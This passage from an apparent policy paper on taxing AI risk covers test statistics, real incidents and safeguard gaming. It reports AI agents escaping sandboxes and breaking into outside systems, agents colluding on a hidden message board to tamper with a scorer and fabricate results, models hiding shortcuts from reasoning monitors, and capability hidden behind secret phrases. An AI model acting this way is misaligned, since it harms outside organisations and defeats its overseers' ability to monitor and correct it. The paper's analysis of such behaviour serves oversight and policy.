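For large n, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or about 300 failures in a million uses. The table applies the rule to the water-plant model's inspections.

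| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million inspections | Tax at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $500m |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 | $15m |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 | $1.5m |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 | $150,000 |

The upper limit is a cautious figure, and a corrective tax should charge for the expected harm, which is lower. How much lower depends on what the assessor believed before the tests. If the assessor thought every failure rate from zero to 100 percent was equally likely, the expected failure rate after n clean tests is 1/(n + 2). With 10,000 tests, that means about 100 failures in a million inspections and a bill of $5 million. An assessor who had good reason to trust the model beforehand would estimate a lower rate. So the same clean record could support a bill of $15 million, $5 million or almost nothing.

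Tests are least informative about the worst outcomes. Suppose the model contaminates a city's water in one of every 100 million inspections, doing $10 billion of harm each time. At a million inspections a year, this adds $100 million a year to the expected harm. The assessor would need 300 million tests without such a failure to show that the rate was no higher than that.

Published test suites are much smaller than that. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an independent record of safety tests, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Repeated runs of a scenario are not independent, because a model that resists a temptation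 once will probably resist it again. If all runs of a scenario had the same result, a perfect score would be equivalent to passing only 25 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 11 percent.

A test like this can easily distinguish Astra from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated 62.8 percent of the time, but it can't show that either is fit for a million inspections. Someone would also have to put a price on the cheating. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The damage might be a few hours' lost work or much more.

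### Why tests and use can differ

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests resemble real use. If they don't, running more of them won't help.

In four incidents in 2026, Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic said in a September assessment that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

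Anthropic has since added tests of this kind. In one, a model can solve a hacking exercise on a simulated internet only by going outside its stated limits. Another gives models tasks they can't finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The table shows how often five Claude models misbehaved.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to get out of the sandbox |
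|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it acted harmfully in a third of the hacking exercises. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in the hacking exercise but was the worst of the five models in the sandbox. An assessor would need to know how often each situation comes up in use to produce a single figure, and Anthropic says it doesn't know this for the hacking exercise. It also warns that the rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour.

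A bill could easily change a hundredfold depending on how often such situations arise, which is the missing figure. Suppose the water-plant model does damage in a third of them. The expected harm is then about $1.7 million a year if they arise once in 10,000 inspections, but about $17,000 if they arise once in a million.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, and the usual worry is that it behaves better. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Suppose the water-plant model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Only 1,000 of its 10,000 clean tests are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit rises tenfold and the tax at that limit rises from $15 million to $150 million. If it recognised every test, the clean record would provide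 no such evidence.

Anthropic's hacking exercise may instead overstate the danger. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model correctly treated something about the setting as fake in its written reasoning. The models might have behaved better if they had thought the stakes were real.

A model that behaves well whenever it believes the world is real is still dangerous if it too readily believes it is in a simulation. In one real incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was on the real internet, and 15 outside systems installed malicious software that it had published. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the setting was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

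An assessor also can't safely rely on a model's own account of what it believed. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept treating their targets as part of the exercise. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had leaned towards that view despite considerable evidence against it, and it regretted making such strong claims based on what the models wrote. A tax office that had used the July account to settle the bill would have had to reopen it.

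Training can make written reasoning even less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, talk of shortcuts that game the scoring fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

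Solution features associated with shortcuts also became 26 percent more common. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions. An assessor who measured propensity by searching the reasoning for these mentions would have cut the charge by 61 percent, even though the model was probably taking more shortcuts than before.

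The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Assessors may therefore have less reasoning to read, regardless of what developers do.

A model's actions are better evidence than its reasoning. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, those that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the behaviour because they accepted the claim that the setting was a simulation. The monitors that block attempts to escape a sandbox reliably caught it.

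### What models have done to real systems

Evidence from real incidents does not depend on whether a test was realistic enough. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several more such incidents. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, accessed data that a website had restricted, and worked around the limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

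A charge for the harm these actions did would be tiny. They matter more as evidence of the model's propensity to misbehave, but calculating a rate from a list of incidents requires counting how many chances the model had to misbehave.

Anthropic's search for break-ins shows how much depends on that count. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. It found three incidents across six runs, or one run in 23,500, but missed a fourth incident that involved a single run. A much wider scan of 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, which makes seven runs, or one in about 69 million. That rate is some 3,000 times lower, presumably because Claude had no opportunity to attack anyone in most of the extra transcripts. A developer would probably report the lower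 rate on its tax return.

Routine monitoring gives more useful figures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its responses (100 per million) and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002 percent (2 per million). These figures include only the cases the monitor detected. If it detected only half, the true limits would be twice as high. An assessor would have to plant some misbehaviour to measure what share the monitor detects.

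The attack on Hugging Face raises a different problem. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the investigation that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published in August. In one week in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

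These 700 failures were not independent, because one agent set up the board, more than 50 had posted on it within a few hours, and hundreds later used a way in that a single agent had designed. When misbehaviour spreads like this, the n in the 3/n rule is the number of separate occasions on which an outbreak could have started. A developer might have millions of clean runs but only 50 weeks without an outbreak. That would put the upper limit on the chance of an outbreak at about 6 percent a week, or around three outbreaks a year.

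An assessor would also have to check the records. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained false results that agents had deliberately produced. The ones the investigators saw were all obvious trials of the method, and agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The investigation covered little beyond that one week, but OpenAI has said that agents had been using such boards since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after the week ended. To set a tax bill for the whole year, an assessor would need records from the rest of the year too.

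### Credit, no credit or extra charges

OpenAI has good reason to base its own safety decisions on a model's capability before it knows how the model will behave. In August it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. It tightened security and paused some internal work on the model (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), even though Astra had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The case for a tax is different because a tax that ignored measured behaviour would treat GPT-6.2 Astra, which later recorded the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, the same as an equally capable model that cheated most of the time.

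Giving no credit for measured behaviour would be simple, and no developer could lower its bill with a model that was merely good at spotting tests. But it would remove a reason to train models to behave better, and training clearly makes a difference. When Anthropic simulated the Hugging Face attack, none of the production models it tested joined in, while a version of Opus 4.8 trained to cheat attacked in 38 percent of runs. Suppose a levy assumed that every model switches off a pump once in 1,000 inspections and charged $50 million for it. A developer that spent $5 million to cut the true rate to once in 10,000 would prevent $45 million of harm a year but save no tax.

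Under partial credit, the assessor would start from the same $50 million and reduce it only as far as the evidence allowed. After 10,000 clean and realistic tests, the charge at the upper limit would be $15 million. Another 90,000 clean tests would reduce it to $1.5 million, so they would be worth running if they cost less than $150 each.

The assessor should also allow for the chance that the tests are misleading. Suppose it puts that chance at 10 percent and, for the case where they are misleading, assumes the standard rate of once in 1,000. The charge is then $18.5 million after 10,000 clean tests and about $6.4 million after 100,000, and more testing cannot bring it below $5 million. To go lower, the developer would have to show that its tests predict what monitors record in real use. Nobody has good evidence for the 10 percent, but any figure above zero would also set a minimum charge.

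The tax office could avoid some of this guesswork if it only added charges after bad conduct. It might learn of that conduct through existing reporting duties. Developers who sign the AI Office's Code commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them without undue delay. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the worst.

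Such a tax would still need a starting charge. If it were low, an untested model would get full credit for good behaviour until something went wrong. A high starting charge would have the same problem as a tax that gives no credit for good behaviour, because even a developer with an excellent record could never pay less than that.

Extra charges would also penalise developers for looking for incidents. Anthropic came across its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, mentions only three affected organisations. Suppose an incident adds $9 million to a developer's bill, and outsiders have a 20 percent chance of discovering it if the developer doesn't report it. Reporting it would cost the developer $9 million, while keeping quiet would cost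 $1.8 million on average. For reporting to be cheaper, the charge for an incident that outsiders discover first would have to exceed $45 million.

Bad conduct should still raise the bill, and the statistics already allow for this. One failure in 10,000 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3 to about 4.7 in 10,000, and the charge from $15 million to about $24 million. Partial credit that rises or falls with the evidence can therefore replace most of a separate penalty, but not the extra charge for concealment.

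That works for switched-off pumps, which are common enough to count, but not for the contaminated city. Ten years without such a disaster would mean 10 million clean inspections, and the upper limit on the rate would still be 30 times the example's assumed rate of one in 100 million. The $100 million charge for that risk should therefore stay on the bill however well the model has behaved.

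## Whether crediting safeguards rewards appearances

A tax on residual risk depends on an estimate of that risk. The developer saves tax whenever the estimate falls, even if the risk itself has hardly changed, and lowering the estimate may cost less than lowering the risk. A cosmetic safeguard is one that lowers the assessed risk much more than the real risk. For instance, a filter trained on the attacks in a well-known test might block all of them but miss most of the attacks that criminals use.

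### A filter that only passes the test

Suppose the developer of the water-plant model has one more option, a cosmetic filter that costs $5 million a year. It lowers the assessed risk to $40 million but leaves the true expected harm at $190 million. These figures are invented, like the others for this model. The table shows what each option costs under a residual levy at a rate of 1.

| Safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Assessed risk, and so tax | Developer's total cost | True harm | Society's total cost |
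|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200m | $200m | $200m | $200m |
| Cosmetic | $5m | $40m | $45m | $190m | $195m |
| Basic | $10m | $80m | $90m | $80m | $90m |
| Strong | $40m | $20m | $60m | $20m | $60m |

The cosmetic filter is $45 million to $60 million more profitable than strong safeguards, so a developer that cares only about profit buys the filter. Society is then $135 million a year worse off than it would be with strong safeguards.

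Even so, the residual levy doesn't always do worse than the raw levy, which gives the developer no reason to buy any safeguards. If the model earns $250 million a year, society gains $55 million under the residual levy with the cosmetic filter and $50 million under the raw levy. Compared with a raw levy, cosmetic safeguards do the most damage when they let the developer release a model that isn't worth having without real safeguards. If the model earns $150 million a year, for example, the raw levy stops its release, but the filter lets the developer release it and make $105 million a year while society loses $45 million.

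### How often the tax office has to catch it

Let p be the chance that the tax office discovers what the filter really does and collects the missing $150 million. The developer's expected cost, in millions of dollars, is then 45 + 150p. This reaches 60 when p is 0.1, so a 10 percent chance of detection removes the filter's advantage. If the office also charges a penalty equal to the unpaid tax, detection costs the developer $300 million, and a 5 percent chance is enough.

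More generally, cheating stops paying when

p > A / (G(1 + k))

Here A is what the developer saves by cheating instead of choosing its best honest option, G is the unpaid tax, and k is the penalty as a multiple of G.

The thresholds of 10 and 5 percent are low because real safeguards cost little. They rise quickly if those safeguards are worse or unavailable.

| Best real safeguards available | Cost of the best honest option | Saved by cheating | Detection needed, back tax only | Detection needed, with an equal penalty |
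|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | $60m | $15m | 10% | 5% |
| Basic | $90m | $45m | 30% | 15% |
| None | $195m | $150m | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, an honest developer still buys the filter, because it prevents $10 million of harm for $5 million, but declares the true risk of $190 million. Without a penalty, a developer caught cheating would owe only the tax an honest developer would have paid, so it would lose nothing by trying.

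Delay also raises the thresholds. If the office takes ten years to find out and the developer discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the $150 million is equivalent to about $58 million today, and the 10 percent threshold becomes 26 percent. Charging interest at the same rate would bring the threshold back to 10 percent.

### Paying for the measurable part of a job

The same problem arises when employers decide how to pay people. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask why so many workers get a fixed wage, even where employers have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. They answer that most jobs have several parts and an employer can measure only some of them. A school that pays teachers for test scores will get more test preparation and less of the work that tests don't measure, such as encouraging curiosity. If the neglected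 work matters enough, the school does better with a weak bonus or none.

In the simplest version of their model, the employer can measure one part of the job exactly and the other not at all. The best reward for each extra unit of measured work is then

b₁ − s × b₂

where b₁ is the value of that unit, b₂ is the value of a unit of unmeasured work, and s is how much unmeasured work the worker drops to do it. Suppose an hour that safety staff spend blocking known attacks prevents $1,000 of expected harm, while an hour spent looking for unknown attacks prevents $2,000. If each extra hour on known attacks takes half an hour from the search for unknown ones, the best reward is $1,000 − 0.5 × $2,000, or zero.

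This argument for ignoring safeguards altogether is strong only if s is large, that is, if a worker on a fixed wage would do a fair amount of the unmeasured work without extra pay. The water-plant developer buys no safeguards unless it is rewarded for them, so it has no unmeasured safety work to neglect. Real developers fall somewhere between the two, because they do some safety work for their customers, their reputations and their own peace of mind. Rewarding them only for what a test measures could drive out some work that matters more.

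The cosmetic filter prevents $10 million of harm, so b₁ in the formula is small, but it earns $160 million of tax relief because the test measures its effect badly. A better test would fix this and still reward real safeguards.

Faivre and Cen warn that firms offered tax credits for meeting safety benchmarks may pass the formal test "while changing little about underlying risk". They want policymakers to choose the benchmarks carefully, update them and watch for gaming. A single pass mark would be especially easy to game. If a developer received all the relief once its filter blocked 80 percent of attacks, it would save millions by going from 79 to 80 percent but get no further relief for reaching 99 percent.

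They also expect AI companies to have the money and skill to shape a tax, including the proxies that firms report, while legislators are writing it. If a developer persuaded the legislature to adopt a benchmark that its filter already passed, it wouldn't need to cheat.

### Banks that rated their own loans

Banks have faced something close to a levy on assessed risk since 2007. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses. Banks find capital expensive, so requiring more of it for riskier loans works much like a tax on risk. Basel I, the earlier international rules, sorted loans into a few broad categories and set a flat capital requirement for each. This encouraged banks to pick the riskiest loans in a category, because those paid more interest and needed no extra capital. Basel II instead let banks with approved models base the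 requirement on their own estimates of each borrower's chance of default.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that chose to use their own risk estimates to set their capital requirements. The banks moved their loans to the new system gradually, so one bank's estimate of a company's chance of default could affect that bank's capital requirement while another bank's estimate for the same company did not. For the same company in the same year, the estimated chance of default was 22 to 29 percent lower where it affected capital requirements. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent. They charged higher interest on loans under the new system than on their other loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

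Supervisors approved each model, required banks to have used it internally for at least three years, and made them validate it annually. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. The gap between capital requirements and losses was larger where banks estimated more of the inputs themselves.

Behn and his co-authors compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They don't describe it as outright fraud. Estimates for existing borrowers did not fall significantly when their loans moved to the new system, and the underestimates were worst for loans made after the reform. An AI developer could also underestimate risk without lying, for example by trying ten filters and submitting the one that happened to score best. A penalty for dishonesty would be hard to apply then, but the tax office could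 still collect the back tax.

Plosser and Santos (2014) found in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain. They compared the estimates of 15 banks that shared the same large loans. Banks with less capital reported chances of default up to one percentage point lower, enough to improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by up to 33 percent. The bias was concentrated in loans to private companies, which outsiders know less about. Plosser and Santos also point out that the rules set no specific penalty for a model that performed badly.

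Banks did face a penalty for under-reporting their trading risk. A bank had to report the daily loss it expected to exceed on only one trading day in 100, and regulators counted how often its losses exceeded that figure. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, examined 497 quarterly records from large banks between 2002 and 2013. After a typical fall in a bank's capital (one standard deviation), losses exceeded the reported figure 1.17 more times in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 times per quarter. A bank short of capital had an obvious reason to report less risk now and face the consequences later. An AI company short of cash might reason the same way. If it valued a dollar today as much as two dollars later, the chance of detection needed to deter it from using the cosmetic filter would double from 10 to 20 percent.

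The penalty was also small and came in steps. Regulators multiplied a bank's reported risk by three to set its capital requirement, and raised the multiplier when the bank had five or more breaches in a year, to a maximum of four for ten or more, an increase of at most a third. In the water-plant example, a surcharge of a third on the $40 million assessment would bring the filter's total cost to about $58 million. Strong safeguards cost $60 million, so cheating would still be cheaper even if the office caught it every time. The first step brought extra scrutiny as well as more capital, and banks just past it had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just short of it. Begley and colleagues explain that banks past the line had already incurred much of the penalty and so had less to lose. A penalty that grows with the unpaid tax avoids this problem.

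The evidence from banks is a serious warning, but the bias was much smaller than the cosmetic filter's. If the true requirement was 76 percent above the reported one, banks held about 57 percent of the capital they should have, whereas the cosmetic filter cuts the tax to 21 percent of what it should be. An error similar to the banks' would cut the tax on a model with strong safeguards from $20 million to about $11 million, and the developer would still have good reason to buy the safeguards.

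Behn and colleagues see their results as support for simpler rules that give banks less discretion, which would count in favour of a raw levy. But they did not weigh the new system's drawbacks against its benefits. The flat charges of Basel I also had the raw levy's main weakness, since a bank gained nothing by choosing the safer loan within a category. Later rules kept banks' own models but limited how far those models could reduce required capital.

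The comparison with AI is imperfect in two ways. Banks produced the estimates themselves, whereas a tax office could have outsiders attack a developer's safeguards, if the law gave them access. But bank estimates are easier to check, because loans default often enough for researchers to test the estimates within a few years, and trading losses can show up the next day. Nobody can check an estimate of a once-in-a-century catastrophe that way. Even trading models can seem accurate for a long time. The banks in Begley's sample averaged only 0.09 breaches a quarter from 2002 to 2006, then 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, during the financial crisis.

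### Cars that recognised the test

A regulator that tests results instead of relying on companies' models can still be misled. American regulators tested the emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars, but the company had installed software to cheat the test. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the software detected official emissions tests and turned the full pollution controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. A reported 11 million cars worldwide had the software (Congressional Research Service, 2016). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first notice of violation in September 2015, covering car models going back to 2009.

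EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* lists a settlement of up to $14.7 billion in 2016 and penalties of $4.3 billion in 2017. The EPA counts about 590,000 affected cars in the United States, so the two sums come to as much as $32,000 a car. If honest controls would have cost Volkswagen a hypothetical $1,000 more per car, cheating would have saved money on average only if the chance of getting caught was below about 3 percent. Large penalties deter only companies that expect them and think they might be caught, and Volkswagen evidently didn't expect to be caught and penalized so heavily.

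An AI developer could cheat in much the same way by applying stricter filters to accounts it recognised as testers'. It might even restrict testers more by accident, if its monitoring flagged them as suspicious but missed more careful criminals.

In some respects cheating would be easier for an AI developer than it was for Volkswagen. Anyone could buy a Volkswagen, drive it on an ordinary road and measure the exhaust, and regulators uncovered the software after independent analysis. An AI developer keeps its model on its own computers, sees who is asking what, and can change a filter overnight. Expected harm is also harder to measure than exhaust. But cheating would be harder in another respect, because people who attack safeguards can try something new each time, whereas the emissions test was predictable enough for a computer in the car to recognise.

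### Carbon credits without monitoring plans

American tax officials already administer tax relief that depends on technical evidence from another agency. Since 2008, the United States has given companies the 45Q tax credit for capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground. To claim it, companies were supposed to have an EPA-approved plan for monitoring and verifying the storage.

Tax Notes' *TIGTA Says Numerous Improper Carbon Oxide Credits Claimed* (2020) reproduces a letter about these credits from the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. From 2010 to 2019, ten taxpayers claimed 99.9 percent of the credits, worth more than $1 billion. They claimed 87 percent of that, about $894 million, without an approved plan. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had disallowed about $531 million of the $894 million after audits, leaving about $363 million.

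In the Washington Examiner's *Treasury watchdog finds hundreds of millions in improperly claimed carbon capture tax*, defenders of the credit said that companies sometimes try to cheat on their taxes and that the IRS brings them into compliance when it catches them. The IRS caught a majority of the improper claims by value, far above the 10 percent needed in the water-plant example. But that threshold assumes a cheap honest alternative. A company that couldn't get a plan approved had none, like the developer with no real safeguards to buy. If the IRS only takes back the credit, without penalties or interest, such a company loses nothing by claiming it.

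These claims are better evidence of weak administration than of cosmetic safeguards. Some of these companies may have stored every tonne of carbon even without a plan. The EPA publishes the plans it has approved on its website, so anyone at the IRS could have looked them up, but the instructions for IRS examiners did not tell them to coordinate with the EPA. If officials can miss the absence of a public document, they could certainly miss a filter that works badly. An AI levy would need the assessor's findings to reach the tax office automatically.

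The IRS now requires companies to attach the approved plan to their tax return or link to it, according to GAO's *Carbon Capture Tax Credit* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office. But the EPA has proposed ending the reporting programme that the IRS relies on to verify how much carbon is stored. The IRS has prepared a substitute, in which an independent engineer or geologist certifies the company's report. Companies can now sell their credits, which makes it harder to recover money after an audit, and staff cuts have delayed audits. A levy that credited AI safeguards would depend on the same sort of technical staff and outside data for as long as it lasted.

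### Making appearances pay less

Unannounced tests are the most direct remedy. Assessors could open accounts that look like ordinary customers' and use attacks that the developer has never seen. Repeating a familiar test won't expose the cosmetic filter, because the developer designed the filter to pass it. But if an assessor runs 12 different tests a year, and each has an independent 1 in 100 chance of exposing the filter, the chance that at least one will expose it is about 11 percent, just above the threshold for back tax alone.

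A competent test should do much better than that. The cosmetic filter is assessed as stopping 80 percent of the harm but really stops 5 percent. If harm is proportional to the number of attacks that get through, about 4 of 20 new attacks would succeed if the developer's claim were true, but the true figure is about 19. A gap that large is easy to see without advanced statistics. Smaller exaggerations are harder to detect but also save less tax. The danger is greatest in weight security and customer checks, where assessors have to rely partly on judgement.

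The office could also withhold credit until it approves the evidence. The IRS does this for companies that turn captured carbon into products. They must first submit an analysis of how much carbon dioxide they keep out of the air. GAO reports that by January 2026 the IRS had approved 26 of 54 such cases and rejected 22, often because of errors in the method or unsuitable data. Officials find it easier to correct mistakes at this stage than in an audit. Companies complain of long delays, which would be a bigger problem for AI developers because they release new models every few months.

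An approval also has to lapse when the facts change. Under the carbon rules, a company can usually rely on its approval for another year or two, unless changes to its process reduce the approved ratio of carbon saved by more than 0.05. That tolerance would be too loose for highly effective AI safeguards. If the share of harm removed fell from 0.90 to 0.85, the water-plant model's residual risk would rise by half, from $20 million to $30 million, without triggering a new review. A sensible rule would instead limit how much the remaining harm could grow before a new review was required.

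Back tax is useful even when assessors don't notice at first that a safeguard is cosmetic, as long as the developer can still pay. The law could charge interest, allow enough time for problems to surface, and require developers to post a deposit or buy insurance to cover what they might owe. It should also refund developers when a safeguard turns out to work better than the assessor thought. Otherwise honest developers would owe more when the assessor overrated a safeguard but get nothing back when the assessor underrated one.

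Finally, the levy could give developers credit only for how their systems hold up when attacked, not for having a filter or publishing a policy. Developers could also forecast outcomes that assessors can count, as banks do with trading losses. Anthropic's forecast of how often public jailbreaks would be available is one example. The Volkswagen case shows that testing results isn't enough if the company can recognise the test, so this approach works only in combination with unannounced tests.

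### Hiding capability under a raw levy

A tax on raw capabilities removes the reward for cosmetic safeguards, but it rewards developers for making a model look less capable than it is. A developer could give testers poor tools, train the model to do badly on anything that resembles a hacking test, or teach it to show a skill only after a secret phrase. If the tax used model size or training compute as a proxy for capability, the developer might not need to hide any capabilities. Faivre and Cen warn that thresholds based on these measures give firms a reason to restructure to avoid them.

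Suppose the water-plant developer can spend $1 million to make the model's raw hazard look like $100 million instead of $200 million. Under the raw levy, this saves $100 million in tax. Under the residual levy, with safeguards that remove nine-tenths of the harm, it saves $10 million, because the bill falls from $20 million to $10 million. A residual levy is open to both kinds of deception, but the reward for hiding capability is ten times as large here under the raw levy.

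Back tax alone would barely deter this trick. The developer gains $99 million after paying for the trick and risks $100 million in back tax, so the office would need a 99 percent chance of detecting it. Adding a penalty equal to the back tax would lower the required chance to just under 50 percent. Use of the cosmetic filter was easier to deter because the developer could save nearly as much honestly by adopting strong safeguards.

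A developer that wants to charge for a capable model has to show customers what it can do, which makes its abilities somewhat harder to hide. To avoid arguments over what counts as AI, Faivre and Cen suggest that a government could tax firms based on how they market themselves. A tax office could similarly base the water-plant developer's tax on what it tells security firms about the model's ability to find flaws in software. This would work less well for skills that nobody advertises, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, because a developer could hide them without losing sales.

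## How the choice changes for open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Suppose the water-plant developer published its model's weights instead of keeping them on its own computers. The raw hazard would still be $200 million a year, but most of the strong safeguards that had cut the residual risk to $20 million would stop working. (The figures for this model are invented here too.)

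### Which safeguards survive publication

Whoever runs a downloaded model can leave out its filters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think such tools are worth releasing with a model but call them "trivial" for users to disable. Customer checks and account bans don't stop people from using a downloaded copy, because they don't need an account. The developer also can't monitor what people ask a model that runs on their own machines.

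The developer also loses the power to repair or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published the same year, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month. Once a developer publishes the weights, securing them no longer serves a purpose, and the duty to do so under the AI Office's Code ends.

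Every downloaded copy comes with its refusal training, but people can remove it. OpenAI researchers produced a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost no unsafe requests and was about as capable as before (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). An attacker doesn't need the skill to do this, because one expert team can publish an altered copy for everybody else to use (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered to disable their safeguards.

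Some open-weight models refuse few dangerous requests even before anyone modifies them. The non-profit SaferAI gave hacking and biology tasks to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed. The safeguards allowed the model to help develop software attacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did.

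A record of good behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence of safety for open-weight models, because it applies to the version the developer published and much less to the thousands of versions that others may make from it. Tse and colleagues warn that even people who adapt a model with harmless data can weaken its safety training by accident.

The cost of running a very large model still keeps some attackers out, so Tse and colleagues think the risk at the frontier comes mostly from people with money and expertise. But this barrier is weak, because an attack can cost very little. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models. The cost of running a model with a given level of capability also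 tends to fall. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes one from 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

### How long data filtering lasts

Filtering a model's training data is the most durable safeguard for open weights. Anyone who has the weights can switch off the model's refusals, but they would have to teach it whatever the filtering left out.

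In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents. One version of the filter removed everything flagged, about 8 or 9 percent of all documents. In another, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

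The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary ones on unrelated subjects, but no better than chance on one of two tests of knowledge related to biological weapons. They still showed substantial resistance to learning this material when the researchers trained them further on 305 million tokens of relevant text, in up to 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training.

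That is a big improvement, but O'Brien and his co-authors admit that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, and none of the defences they tested held against their strongest attack. The models were weak by current standards, and multiple-choice questions about biology don't measure whether anyone could build a weapon.

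In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues measured the cost of undoing this kind of safeguard in models that predict the properties of proteins, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger models trained without data on viruses lost more of their ability with viral proteins than smaller ones did, but kept almost all of their ability with other proteins. The paper cites a similar pattern in ordinary language models from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Restoring the lost ability through further training cost more as the models grew, but even for the largest it took only about $80 of computing.

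*Deep Ignorance* estimates that undoing its filtering would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. The data could matter more than the price of computing. O'Brien and colleagues spent more than $200,000 making their dataset and tests, which are fairly harmless, and they expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble. An assessor therefore has to ask what data each kind of attacker could get.

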